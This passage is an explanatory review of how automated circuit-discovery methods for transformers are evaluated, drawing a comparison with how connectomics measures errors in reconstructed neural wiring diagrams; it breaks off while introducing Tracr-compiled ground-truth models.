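# Validating automatically discovered circuits in neural networks against known ground truth

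## What is a circuit, how do programs find one, and why is the result hard to check?

A circuit is a small part of an artificial neural network that produces one particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs by studying its internal parts. Programmers don't write these algorithms. Training produces them by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out how it works.

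For several years researchers searched for circuits by hand, switching off one component after another and noting what changed. Since 2023 programs have done much of this search, which is called circuit discovery. Such a program returns a diagram of components and connections, which may include connections that play no part in the real computation (spurious edges) and may omit connections that do (missing edges). Connectomics, a field of neuroscience, has long dealt with a similar problem. Its programs trace nerve cells through stacks of microscope images to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses between them, and people then look for the programs' mistakes and correct them. A neuroscientist who doubts a connection can go back to the image, but a circuit researcher has no equivalent image to check.

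### The network as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP block takes its input from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to that total.

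Since the total is a sum, we can split it into its terms. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) writes each component's input as the embedding plus the separate outputs of everything upstream. This gives a computational graph whose nodes are the components. An edge from u to v stands for the part of v's input that came from u. A circuit is a subset of these edges, together with the nodes they connect.

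The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small, which circuit researchers still study more than any other model, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model's graph. Most of these lead into attention heads, because each head is usually given three separate inputs: a query and a key, which determine where the head takes information from, and a value, which determines what it copies. A head in the lowest layer receives only the embedding, while a head in the top layer receives the embedding and the outputs of the 143 components in the layers below. The 144 heads have 31,320 incoming edges in total. The MLP blocks, which also receive from the heads in their own layer, add 1,014, and the model's final output adds 157.

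Any subset of those edges is a candidate circuit, and the number of subsets has nearly 9,800 digits, so no program can try them all. Larger models have even more edges. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B, and Bhaskar and colleagues give 3.88 million for CodeLlama-13B.

Researchers choose how detailed to make the graph. They can also make each neuron a node, or give each component a separate node for every token position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "circuit" as an operational term. The circuit a search finds depends on how researchers define the graph, select the edges and measure success.

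### The standard example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task that most later work reuses. The model has to continue an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before the scores become probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the strength of the preference by subtracting the repeated name's logit from the correct name's, and the average difference was 3.56.

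Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads. Some of the heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and heads called name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. However, two "negative" name movers make the right answer less likely. And when Wang and colleagues disabled all the ordinary name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that had previously contributed little began copying the name instead.

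### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its signal and observing how the output changes. Downstream components still need an input, so researchers replace the signal in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a collection of prompts, and resampling with its value on one other prompt, usually a "corrupted" version of the original that lacks the feature under study. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely completions.

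These replacements test slightly different things. Zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a signal's average as a constant offset. Replacing a signal with its mean keeps that offset and removes only what varies. Resampling gives each signal a value the model really produces, but the result then depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, points out that if the corrupted IOI sentence only swaps in a random name, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one.

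Faithfulness extends the same test to a whole circuit. One runs the model on a prompt while ablating every edge outside the circuit. The components inside compute as usual, though from inputs that are now partly replacements. Then one compares the output with that of the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, define the score as a negative Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

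F(C) = − average over prompts x of Σ P(y | x) · log [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ]

Here P is the full model's probability for each possible next token y, Q is the probability when only circuit C is intact, and the sum is over all tokens. The divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and positive otherwise, so the best possible faithfulness is 0.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a toy network can answer only "Mary" or "John", and three heads feed the output directly. On the IOI sentence, head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", head B adds 1.0, and head C subtracts 0.5. The total is 2.5, which gives "Mary" a probability of 92.4%. On the corrupted sentence, A and C contribute nothing, but B still adds 1.0 because it favours the more common name.

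| Circuit | Logit difference, resampling | Faithfulness, resampling | Logit difference, zero ablation | Faithfulness, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.047 |
| A alone | 3.0 | −0.008 | 2.0 | −0.010 |
| Empty | 1.0 | −0.121 | 0 | −0.425 |

Under resampling, A and C together match the full model perfectly, because the corrupted sentence supplies B's constant 1.0. Zero ablation removes that constant, and A alone scores better than A and C together, even though the network is the same. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods in real comparisons.

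Many papers instead use a normalised score, which Mueller and colleagues write as (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), where m is a task measure such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, and by that measure their 26 heads achieved 87% of the model's performance. The normalised score can also exceed 1. In the toy network under resampling, A alone scores (3.0 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0), or 1.33, because the circuit leaves out the head that worked against the answer.

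### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the manual routine with a program called ACDC, and most later methods adopt its problem setup. ACDC starts with the whole graph and a threshold τ. It works backwards from the output, testing each node's incoming edges in turn. To test an edge, it ablates the edge, runs the model, and computes the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the ablation raises the divergence by less than τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it keeps the edge. The remaining edges are the circuit.

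In the toy network, ACDC deletes B because removing it does not raise the divergence. It keeps A because removing A would raise the divergence to 0.243. Removing C raises it by 0.0076, so ACDC deletes C at a threshold of 0.01 and keeps it at 0.005. Conmy and colleagues saw the same dependence on the threshold in GPT-2 small, where ACDC recovered the negative heads of the IOI circuit only at very low thresholds. A low threshold also keeps more edges of every kind.

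When an automated search works, the circuit it returns is small. In a task called Greater-Than, the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges for this task, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The search is greedy, meaning that it never undoes a deletion. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, the program deletes the first one it tests, because removing it changes nothing, and keeps the other, which is now needed. Which head ends up in the circuit therefore depends on the order of the search, and Conmy and colleagues found one task where the order affected their results. The search is also slow, since it runs the model once for every edge.

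Limited numerical precision can also make the scores of weak edges wrong. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, a 2026 paper, compared edge scores from a widely used library at its default precision with exact scores. In three settings with GPT-2 models, 19%, 46% and 59% of the scores were off by more than 10% or had the wrong sign. The errors affect scores below about one millionth, so the ranking of the strongest edges hardly changes, but different weak edges may pass a threshold.

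### EAP and EAP-IG: estimating all edges at once

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids the separate runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one, then make a single backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the output measure changes when a signal changes slightly. EAP multiplies it by the size of the change that ablation would make:

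score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇L

where z and z′ are u's output on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L (the task measure with its sign reversed) at v's input. The program ranks all edges by the absolute size of this score and keeps as many of the top ones as the researcher wants.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between z and z′, which is true in the toy network but often not in real models. Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP's scores and the measured effects of patching the edges, with an R² of 0.27 on a task about completing Python documentation. On average, EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. Even so, it agreed with the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did overall. A method can apparently match a reference circuit, the one researchers use for comparison, without scoring individual edges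 accurately.

EAP can give a score of zero to an edge that matters. Suppose a head's output raises the logit difference one for one until the output reaches 1, and has no effect beyond that. The output is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. KL divergence can't be used as EAP's measure for the same reason. Before any ablation the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so all its gradients are zero there.

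Hanna and colleagues dealt with this by averaging gradients. Their method, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), feeds the model a series of blends of the two prompts' embeddings and takes the gradient at each. They found five steps to be enough. If the head's output in the example changes evenly with the blend, its values at the five steps are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other four values, so the average slope is 0.2, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives an estimated effect of 0.6. This is below the true value of 1, but the method no longer misses the edge, and more steps would bring the estimate closer. On many of the tasks they tried, the resulting circuits were more faithful than EAP's.

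Averaging does not account for interactions between edges. Both methods score each edge as if it were the only one to change, but Wu and Barez stress that the effect of corrupting two edges together is not the sum of their separate effects. Two redundant edges may each score near zero, and the method then drops both from the circuit.

### Subnetwork probing and Edge Pruning: learning a mask

Mask learning finds a circuit by training. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) multiplied each weight of a network by a mask, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent tunes the masks so that the network still performs the task, while a penalty pushes as many as possible to zero. Conmy and colleagues adapted this method, called subnetwork probing, to circuits by putting the masks on heads and MLP blocks and training them to keep the KL divergence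 low. Each mask interpolates a component's output between its clean and corrupted values. Because the masks are on nodes, every edge between two surviving nodes counts as part of the circuit, so the circuit can include spurious edges.

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge its own mask m. The input to a node v becomes

Σ [ m · z + (1 − m) · z′ ]

summed over all upstream nodes, so that m = 1 passes the clean signal and m = 0 the corrupted one. All the masks train together, which lets the search take account of interactions that ACDC and EAP miss. At the end the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1. On a varied set of IOI sentences Edge Pruning found circuits that were as faithful as those of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. That leaves less room for spurious edges, though it may also mean more missing ones.

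The method needs extra memory, since the program must keep every component's output separately instead of one running total. It also trains on blends of clean and corrupted signals, which do not occur in the final circuit, and rounding each blend to fully clean or fully corrupted may upset the balance reached in training. The more basic worry is that the optimiser can choose any combination of edges that reproduces the output, whether or not the intact model relies on it. Conmy and colleagues saw a hint of this when they ran the searches on "reset" networks as a control. Subnetwork probing still lowered the divergence, especially with zero ablation, which they took as a sign that it is somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

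The methods now in use developed from these. Seth and colleagues' toolkit offers thirteen discovery algorithms, ten of them from the EAP family, with EAP-IG as the recommended default. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, gradient-based scoring and mask learning did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved results.

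### Smaller units: sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs

A whole attention head or MLP block may take part in many unrelated computations, so some researchers look for circuits among finer pieces. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A transcoder is similar, but learns to imitate what an MLP block computes. Circuit Tracing, a 2025 method, uses transcoders to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, in which the nodes are active features and the edges are estimates of how strongly one feature drives another. Such a graph describes a stand-in for the model. Wu and Barez note that these stand-ins frequently fail to reproduce the model's activity and may not capture its real mechanism,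 which adds a source of error in addition to any error from the search. The evidence for the finer units is also mixed. In a separate part of their benchmark, on locating specific concepts inside a model, Mueller and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

### Why the result is hard to check

ACDC deletes an edge when doing so barely raises the KL divergence, and Edge Pruning trains its masks to keep the divergence low. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small, with faithfulness as its reward. Researchers then usually use faithfulness to report the finished circuit's quality. Testing on fresh prompts, as Bhaskar and colleagues do, guards against a circuit that fits only the sentences used in the search. It doesn't help if a wrong circuit scores higher than the right one, and Geng and colleagues report cases where this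 happens.

The toy network already has this problem. Head A alone comes within 0.008 of a perfect score under resampling, yet it leaves out head C, which takes part in the computation on every IOI sentence. Adding B to A and C leaves the score at exactly 0, so faithfulness can't be used to rule out B. We can spot both errors here because we know the table of contributions in advance.

Nobody has a list of the true edges in a naturally trained model's circuit, even for IOI in GPT-2 small after four years of work. Mueller and colleagues observe that if the true circuit were known, one could compute precision, the share of discovered edges that are real, and recall, the share of real edges that the search discovered. They could do so only for a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. The first tests of ACDC and EAP instead used circuits that researchers had found by hand, such as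 Wang and colleagues'. Conmy and colleagues cautioned that these circuits probably contain extraneous edges and lack important ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) add in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that researchers using either kind of test assume there is only one correct circuit.

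## How does connectomics measure the errors in a reconstructed wiring diagram?

To make a connectome, researchers usually stain a piece of brain with heavy metals and photograph it layer by layer with an electron microscope. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu et al., 2020) describes this process for the "hemibrain", a large part of one fruit fly's central brain. The resulting image contains 26 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres wide.

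A program then segments the image, labelling every voxel with the neuron it belongs to. Scheffer and colleagues used flood-filling networks, which are neural networks that trace a neuron outwards from a starting point. The first pass left most neurons in fragments, and a second step, called agglomeration, joined fragments that seemed to belong together. Other programs looked for synapses, each of which in the fly has one release site facing several receiving sites. They found 9.5 million release sites and 64 million receiving sites. Looking up which neuron lies on each side of a synapse turns the labelled image into a graph. After more than 50 person-years of proofreading, the hemibrain's graph has about 25,000 neurons and 3 million connections.

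### Split and merge errors

A split error cuts one neuron into several pieces, and a merge error joins pieces of several neurons into one. *Efficient Connectivity-Preserving Instance Segmentation with Supervoxel-Based Loss Function* (Grim, Chandrashekar and Sümbül, 2025) notes that a branch can be as thin as one voxel and that branches of different neurons often touch. One mislabelled voxel can therefore cut off a whole branch or join two neurons.

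Suppose a neuron receives input from 12 other cells, 4 of them through a single branch. If the program cuts off that branch, the diagram loses 4 of the neuron's connections and gains a fragment with 4 inputs and no cell body. If the program instead fuses the neuron with a neighbour that has 15 inputs, the diagram shows the two cells as one, with up to 27 inputs. Any synapse between them then looks like a synapse from a cell onto itself. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* describes how proofreaders repair both errors. They "clean" a merged neuron by removing the foreign parts and "extend" a split one by adding back the missing parts.

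Some of these errors are hard to spot. *Focused Proofreading* (2014) describes a cell that the program had split at one small branch. Each half looked like a complete neuron, and only a detailed inspection could reveal the thin link between them.

### Where the ground truth comes from

Researchers count these errors by comparing the reconstruction with one they trust more of the same tissue. The trusted reconstruction is usually either a small volume in which people have labelled everything or a set of neurons that they have traced from end to end. Sheridan, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Local shape descriptors for neuron segmentation*, used both for a piece of zebra finch brain. They trained their programs on 33 fully labelled blocks totalling about 200 cubic micrometres. They tested them on 50 skeletons, which are lines that people had traced along the branches of neurons, totalling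 97 millimetres.

Larger references take a lot of work to produce. Plaza and Funke (2018), in *Analyzing Image Segmentation for Connectomics*, mention one from the fly's visual system that took five years of proofreading and is still more than a thousand times smaller than the whole brain. Researchers often save time by correcting a program's output instead of starting from a blank image. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes a reference volume made through repeated rounds of automatic prediction and manual correction. But any of the program's mistakes that the proofreader misses become part of the reference.

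People also make mistakes. According to Scheffer and colleagues, trained proofreaders typically reach a precision and recall of about 0.9 on release sites and 0.8 on receiving sites. So when a program and a person disagree about a receiving site, the person may well be wrong.

Scheffer and colleagues used evidence from outside the image to check the shapes of their neurons, comparing them with light-microscope pictures of genetically labelled cells in other flies where these existed. They also compared neurons of the same type with one another, and some regions with earlier reconstructions. These checks are limited because no two flies have identical brains, and the earlier samples came from flies of different ages, raised under different conditions. Scheffer and colleagues expected the comparison with earlier reconstructions to reveal gross errors, not small ones. Light microscopes also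 have much lower resolution, so their pictures can confirm a neuron's shape far better than its individual synapses.

### Scoring a segmentation

Connectomics uses several measures, which are easier to compare with an invented example. Two neurons, A and B, are equally thick throughout, and each have 10 synapses and a length of 100 µm. The table gives the scores of four reconstructions. Lower scores are better for variation of information, and higher scores are better for the other two measures.

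| Reconstruction | Variation of information (bits) | Expected run length, A and B together (µm) | Neural reconstruction integrity of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons correct | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| A split into 70 µm (7 synapses) and 30 µm (3 synapses) | 0.44 | 79 | 0.70 |
| The same split, with A's 70 µm piece merged into B | 1.27 | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| A whole, but with a 1 µm tip of B (1 synapse) attached to it | 0.08 | 49 | 0.90 |

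**Variation of information** (VI) compares two ways of dividing the same voxels into groups. With S for the reconstruction and G for the ground truth, it is

VI(S, G) = H(S | G) + H(G | S)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(S | G) is the uncertainty that remains about a random voxel's segment once we know its true neuron, so it grows with splits. H(G | S) is the uncertainty about the true neuron once we know the segment, so it grows with merges. In the example, splitting A leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty for voxels in A and none for voxels in B, an average of 0.44. Merging A's longer piece into B adds 0.83 bits, because 85% of all voxels now lie in a segment that contains parts of both neurons.

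VI is still a standard measure. *NeuroMamba* (2026), which presents a new segmentation method, reports it alongside the related adapted Rand error. But VI counts voxels, which are a poor guide to wiring. *Neural Reconstruction Integrity* (Reilly, Garretson and colleagues, 2018) notes that a program can mislabel many voxels along the edge of a thick branch without changing a single connection, but mislabelling a few voxels in the neck of a spine, a tiny knob that carries a synapse, disconnects that synapse from its neuron. The paper also objects that VI is not well behaved for a single neuron, since the neuron's score can change when researchers add ground truth for its neighbours.

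**Expected run length** (ERL) is the average length of the correctly reconstructed piece that contains a random point on a neuron's skeleton. If neuron A is 100 µm long and is split into pieces of 70 and 30 µm, a random point falls on the first with probability 0.7 and on the second with probability 0.3, so A's ERL is (70² + 30²)/100 = 58 µm. A piece that has merged with another neuron counts as zero. If the 70 µm piece merges with neuron B, A's ERL falls to 30²/100 = 9 µm. B's ERL falls to zero, so the average for the two neurons is 4.5 µm.

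**Neural reconstruction integrity** (NRI), the measure that Reilly and colleagues proposed, ignores the shape of the neuron and looks at its synapses in pairs. Two synapses on the same neuron should still share a segment after reconstruction. A pair that does is a true positive (TP), a pair that a split has separated is a false negative (FN), and a pair that a merge has wrongly brought together is a false positive (FP). The score is

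NRI = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

The NRI is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Ten synapses form 45 pairs. If the program splits them into groups of 7 and 3, 21 + 3 = 24 pairs stay together and 21 are separated, so the NRI is 48/69, or about 0.70. Merging the group of 7 with B's 10 synapses adds 70 false pairs and lowers the score to 48/139, or 0.35. Extra synapses, missing synapses and detected synapses assigned the wrong direction also lower the score.

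Plaza and Funke proposed a measure that, unlike these, counts the correct connections between neurons, which is what most users of a connectome care about. They pair each true neuron with at most one segment, usually the one that overlaps it most, and count how many of the true connections appear between the paired segments. They compared an older segmentation program with a newer one on part of the fly's visual system. The newer program did better on every measure, including VI, but it found only 33% of the connections with at least ten synapses, while the older one found 9%. They concluded that measures like VI can over-rate a poor segmentation. Synapses often sit on the thinnest branches, which are the hardest to segment and contribute little to the total volume.

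### Checking synapses and connections

Researchers measure errors in synapse detection with standard precision and recall. Scheffer and colleagues used two detection programs and could trade precision against recall. Pooling both programs' high-confidence detections raised recall, and removing detections that had low confidence in both raised precision.

They also checked finished connections, which can be wrong because the synapse is false or belongs to another neuron. For each of 1,735 neurons, they inspected a sample of 25 incoming and 25 outgoing connections. The median precision was 88% in both directions. Where the diagram had only one synapse between two neurons, that synapse was correct 76% of the time.

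A connection is more likely to be real if it has several synapses. In a sample of 100 connections with two synapses each, 79% of the individual synapses were correct. If errors were independent, both synapses would be wrong in 4.4% of connections (0.21²), and the observed figure was 3%. Scheffer and colleagues therefore treat connections with three to nine synapses as real, but recommend ignoring those with three or fewer unless someone has checked them.

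Having several synapses between the same two neurons also makes up for low recall. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* reports that both sides belong to traced neurons for 52.7% of the synapses in a newer reconstruction of the fly's optic lobe. The figure for the hemibrain is 37.5%. If the gaps fall at random, a connection with ten synapses has a 99.1% chance of having at least one of them appear in the hemibrain's diagram, while a connection with a single synapse has a 37.5% chance of appearing. The hemibrain is therefore much more reliable for identifying strong connections than for establishing that two neurons are unconnected.

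Some teams now measure the remaining errors instead of correcting them all. *The songbird basal ganglia connectome* (Rother, Januszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 8,500 neurons reconstructed with little manual proofreading. The team inspected 775 of them and found about one merge error for every 104 millimetres of neuron. Their synapse detection had an F1 score of 0.88.

### When the measures disagree

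Sheridan and colleagues found that the choice of measure can decide which method looks better. They had trained segmentation networks to predict local shape descriptors, which are simple statistics about the part of a neuron around each voxel, such as its size and direction. On the zebra finch data they compared their best network with a flood-filling network:

| Method | VI, total | VI from merges | Expected run length (µm) |
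|---|---|---|---|
| Local shape descriptors | 2.239 | 1.436 | 13.5 |
| Flood-filling network | 2.256 | 1.118 | 16.7 |

The two methods have practically equal VI, but the flood-filling network is 24% better by ERL because the methods make different mixes of split and merge errors. Subtracting the merge part of VI from the total leaves 0.803 for splits with local shape descriptors and 1.138 with the flood-filling network. VI adds splits and merges together, so the extra merges with local shape descriptors offset the extra splits with the flood-filling network. ERL discards everything that has merged, so local shape descriptors score lower.

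Sheridan and colleagues considered ERL a poor guide to how long proofreading would take. Attaching a small fragment to a large, otherwise perfect neuron lowers ERL far more than joining two small fragments, though a proofreader probably needs the same effort to undo either mistake. ERL also depends on the size of the test volume, because cropping the volume cuts the reference skeletons into shorter pieces, and ERL can't exceed their average length. The ranking of the methods by ERL changed considerably with the volume's size.

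The min-cut metric counts the corrections that a proofreader would have to make. Before agglomeration, a segmentation consists of many small fragments. A graph links the fragments that touch, and the strength of each link is the program's confidence that the two fragments belong together. To undo a merge, a proofreader marks two places that should lie on different neurons, and the software finds the minimum cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total strength whose removal separates them. Each such split counts as one interaction, as does each joining of two pieces of the same neuron. The metric simulates these corrections until the segmentation agrees with the reference skeletons, and the score is the total number of interactions.

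In the invented example, a proofreader can repair the simple split of A with one join. If A's longer piece has been merged into B, the repair takes one cut and then one join. The reconstruction in which the tip of B is attached to A also takes one cut and then one join, assuming that the software cuts in the right place. These last two reconstructions need the same number of edits, yet their VI differs by a factor of almost 16 and their ERL by a factor of 11.

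On real data, VI and the min-cut metric mostly ranked the methods in the same order, which Sheridan and colleagues took as a reason to prefer VI when proofreaders have a cutting tool of this kind. But the evidence is limited. Sheridan and colleagues could apply the metric only to their three smallest zebra finch volumes, because the repeated cuts take so much computation. They couldn't apply it to the flood-filling network because they had only its finished segmentation and not the graph of fragments, so the metric did not resolve the comparison in which VI and ERL disagreed.

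How much harm a merge does also depends on the tools for correcting it. Older pipelines put avoiding merges ahead of almost everything else because people found them so hard to undo. For the hemibrain, Scheffer and colleagues had better software and chose to agglomerate aggressively. This raised the ERL from 163 to 585 µm, but it also raised the share of path length in segments with at least one merge from 0.25% to 27.6%, so both numbers are needed to judge the result. Grim and colleagues likewise report separate figures for splits per neuron, the percentage of skeleton omitted and the percentage merged. Plaza and Funke recommend using many measures because the best one depends on what the connectome is for.

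### How far the comparison with circuits holds

Circuit discovery also produces a graph that may contain errors, but most circuit discovery methods have no step equivalent to segmentation. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, whose boundaries come from the network's design. The table compares this case with a connectome and with circuits whose nodes are learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder.

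| | Connectome | Circuit of heads and MLP blocks | Circuit of learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | A neuron, with a membrane around it | A component that the designers defined | A pattern that an auxiliary network learned |
| Wrong splits and merges of nodes | Common | None, once researchers have chosen the graph | Possible, but hard to define |
| Edge | One or more synapses | A path on which the behaviour depends | An estimated influence of one feature on another |
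| Cause of a spurious edge | A false synapse or a merge | A wrong choice of edge | A wrong choice of edge or a badly drawn feature |
| Cause of a missing edge | An undetected synapse or a split | A wrong choice of edge | A wrong choice of edge or a badly drawn feature |
| Way to check one edge | Look at the image again | Intervene on the network | Intervene, and check the features too |

Precision and recall apply directly to circuits of heads and MLP blocks if the true edges are known. VI, ERL and NRI do not, because they measure whether the pieces of a node have stayed together. A spurious edge is more like a false synapse than a merge, because a merge can create dozens of false connections at once. Subnetwork probing comes closest to producing a merge's effect, because it selects nodes, and one wrongly chosen head can add many spurious edges at once.

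If one attention head does two unrelated jobs, a graph that treats it as a single node resembles a connectome in which two neurons have been wrongly merged. Edge scores can't detect this error because the reference circuit uses the same fixed nodes.

Learned features can be wrongly split or merged. Suppose a model has a single internal signal for "this name has occurred before", but a sparse autoencoder represents it with one feature for men's names and another for women's. Each feature then has only part of the signal's influence, so a search may drop edges that it would have kept for the whole signal. A feature that merges two signals has the edges of both. With a reference set of features, researchers could adapt Plaza and Funke's approach by pairing each reference feature with at most one learned feature and counting the edges that survive, but they usually have no such reference. In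 principle, a neuron's membrane determines where the neuron ends, but nobody has found an equivalent boundary for a feature. *A Path Already Walked*, a position paper on using neuroscience methods in interpretability, cites evidence that sparse autoencoders give inconsistent features across training runs and may not find any canonical set of units.

The larger difference is that an edge in a connectome represents physical wiring, whereas an edge in a circuit represents a connection that a behaviour depends on. We already have a transformer's wiring diagram, complete and without errors, because programmers wrote its full computational graph. *Implementational Mode*, a guide to what counts as evidence for claims about circuits, points out that every head in layer 5 "connects" to every head in layer 9 in this trivial sense. Proposing a circuit means further claiming that the behaviour depends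 on only a few of these connections.

That claim needs a different kind of evidence. The guide requires path patching, which replaces one component's output only where it enters another particular component. The effect should be clearly larger than that of patching comparable paths, and it should run in one direction. Seeing two heads active at the same time isn't enough, because they may be responding to the same words. An edge found by ACDC isn't enough under the guide either, and should be tested again with path patching on held-out data.

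*A Path Already Walked* applies neuroscience's distinctions between three kinds of connectivity to transformers. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, which corresponds to a transformer's weights. Functional connectivity is a statistical association between the activity of two parts. Effective connectivity is the influence of one part on another, which researchers estimate in transformers by patching. A connectome describes structural connectivity, while a circuit is a claim about effective connectivity. A synapse in the hemibrain is there regardless of what the fly was doing, but the importance of an edge in the IOI circuit may depend on the prompts and the kind of ablation. There may also be more than one correct circuit.

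Even a perfect connectome would not settle what a group of neurons does, which is what circuit researchers want to know. The hemibrain images don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, and Scheffer and colleagues left out electrical connections between neurons because they couldn't detect them reliably. A connectome's error rate therefore measures the accuracy of the map, but is little indication of whether anyone has correctly explained what the neurons do.

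*A Path Already Walked* still recommends that interpretability researchers adopt neuroscientists' precautions. Both fields began by studying single units, found that many units respond to mixtures of things, and turned to graphs. Neuroscientists have spent two decades learning how graph statistics can mislead. Anyone who makes a claim about a transformer's graph should state what the nodes are, how effects become edges, which prompts were used, and what behaviour the graph should predict. They should also compare the result with a null model, such as random graphs with the same density and layer order. If the random graphs show the same pattern, the pattern is not evidence of a special organisation.

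The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally, though it lists eight hypotheses and the results that would count against each. The paper also acknowledges that brains are only partly observable, whereas researchers can read and change every number in a transformer, and that the choice of thresholds, prompts and null models leaves a lot of room to get a preferred answer. Most of the tools it recommends describe the shape of a finished graph, which limits their use for checking circuits. They can show that a discovered circuit differs from a random one, but a circuit with many spurious edges may also differ from a random one. In connectomics, Scheffer and colleagues checked for errors more directly in their 1,735 neurons by sampling edges and comparing each with better evidence. They could do this because the synapses were visible in the image.

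## How can a circuit be planted in a network so that the right answer is known?

Neuroscientists also lack a known right answer to check their explanations against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, got around this by trying neuroscience's standard methods on a device that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, an early Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. This gave Jonas and Kording a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, and a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

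In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, as in an ablation, and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not for others. Each transistor does a small part of a simple job such as addition, and a game fails if it needs that job, but a researcher who knew nothing about processors might have mistaken one of the 385 for a "Donkey Kong transistor". An algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections also found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. We can recognise these mistakes only because the chip's design is known, and Jonas and Kording recommended that scientists test their methods on such systems first.

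To test circuit discovery, researchers need a transformer whose circuit they already know. They can get one by compiling a program into weights, training a model to match a circuit they have specified, or confining a new behaviour to a chosen part of a pretrained model.

### Compiling a program into weights

RASP is a small programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. Operations on single tokens become MLP blocks, and operations that gather information from other positions become attention heads.

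One simple program computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". It has three steps:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

On the input "a x b x", the compiled model computes the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
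| Token | a | x | b | x |
| Mark, from the MLP block | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Head's attention to each selected position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
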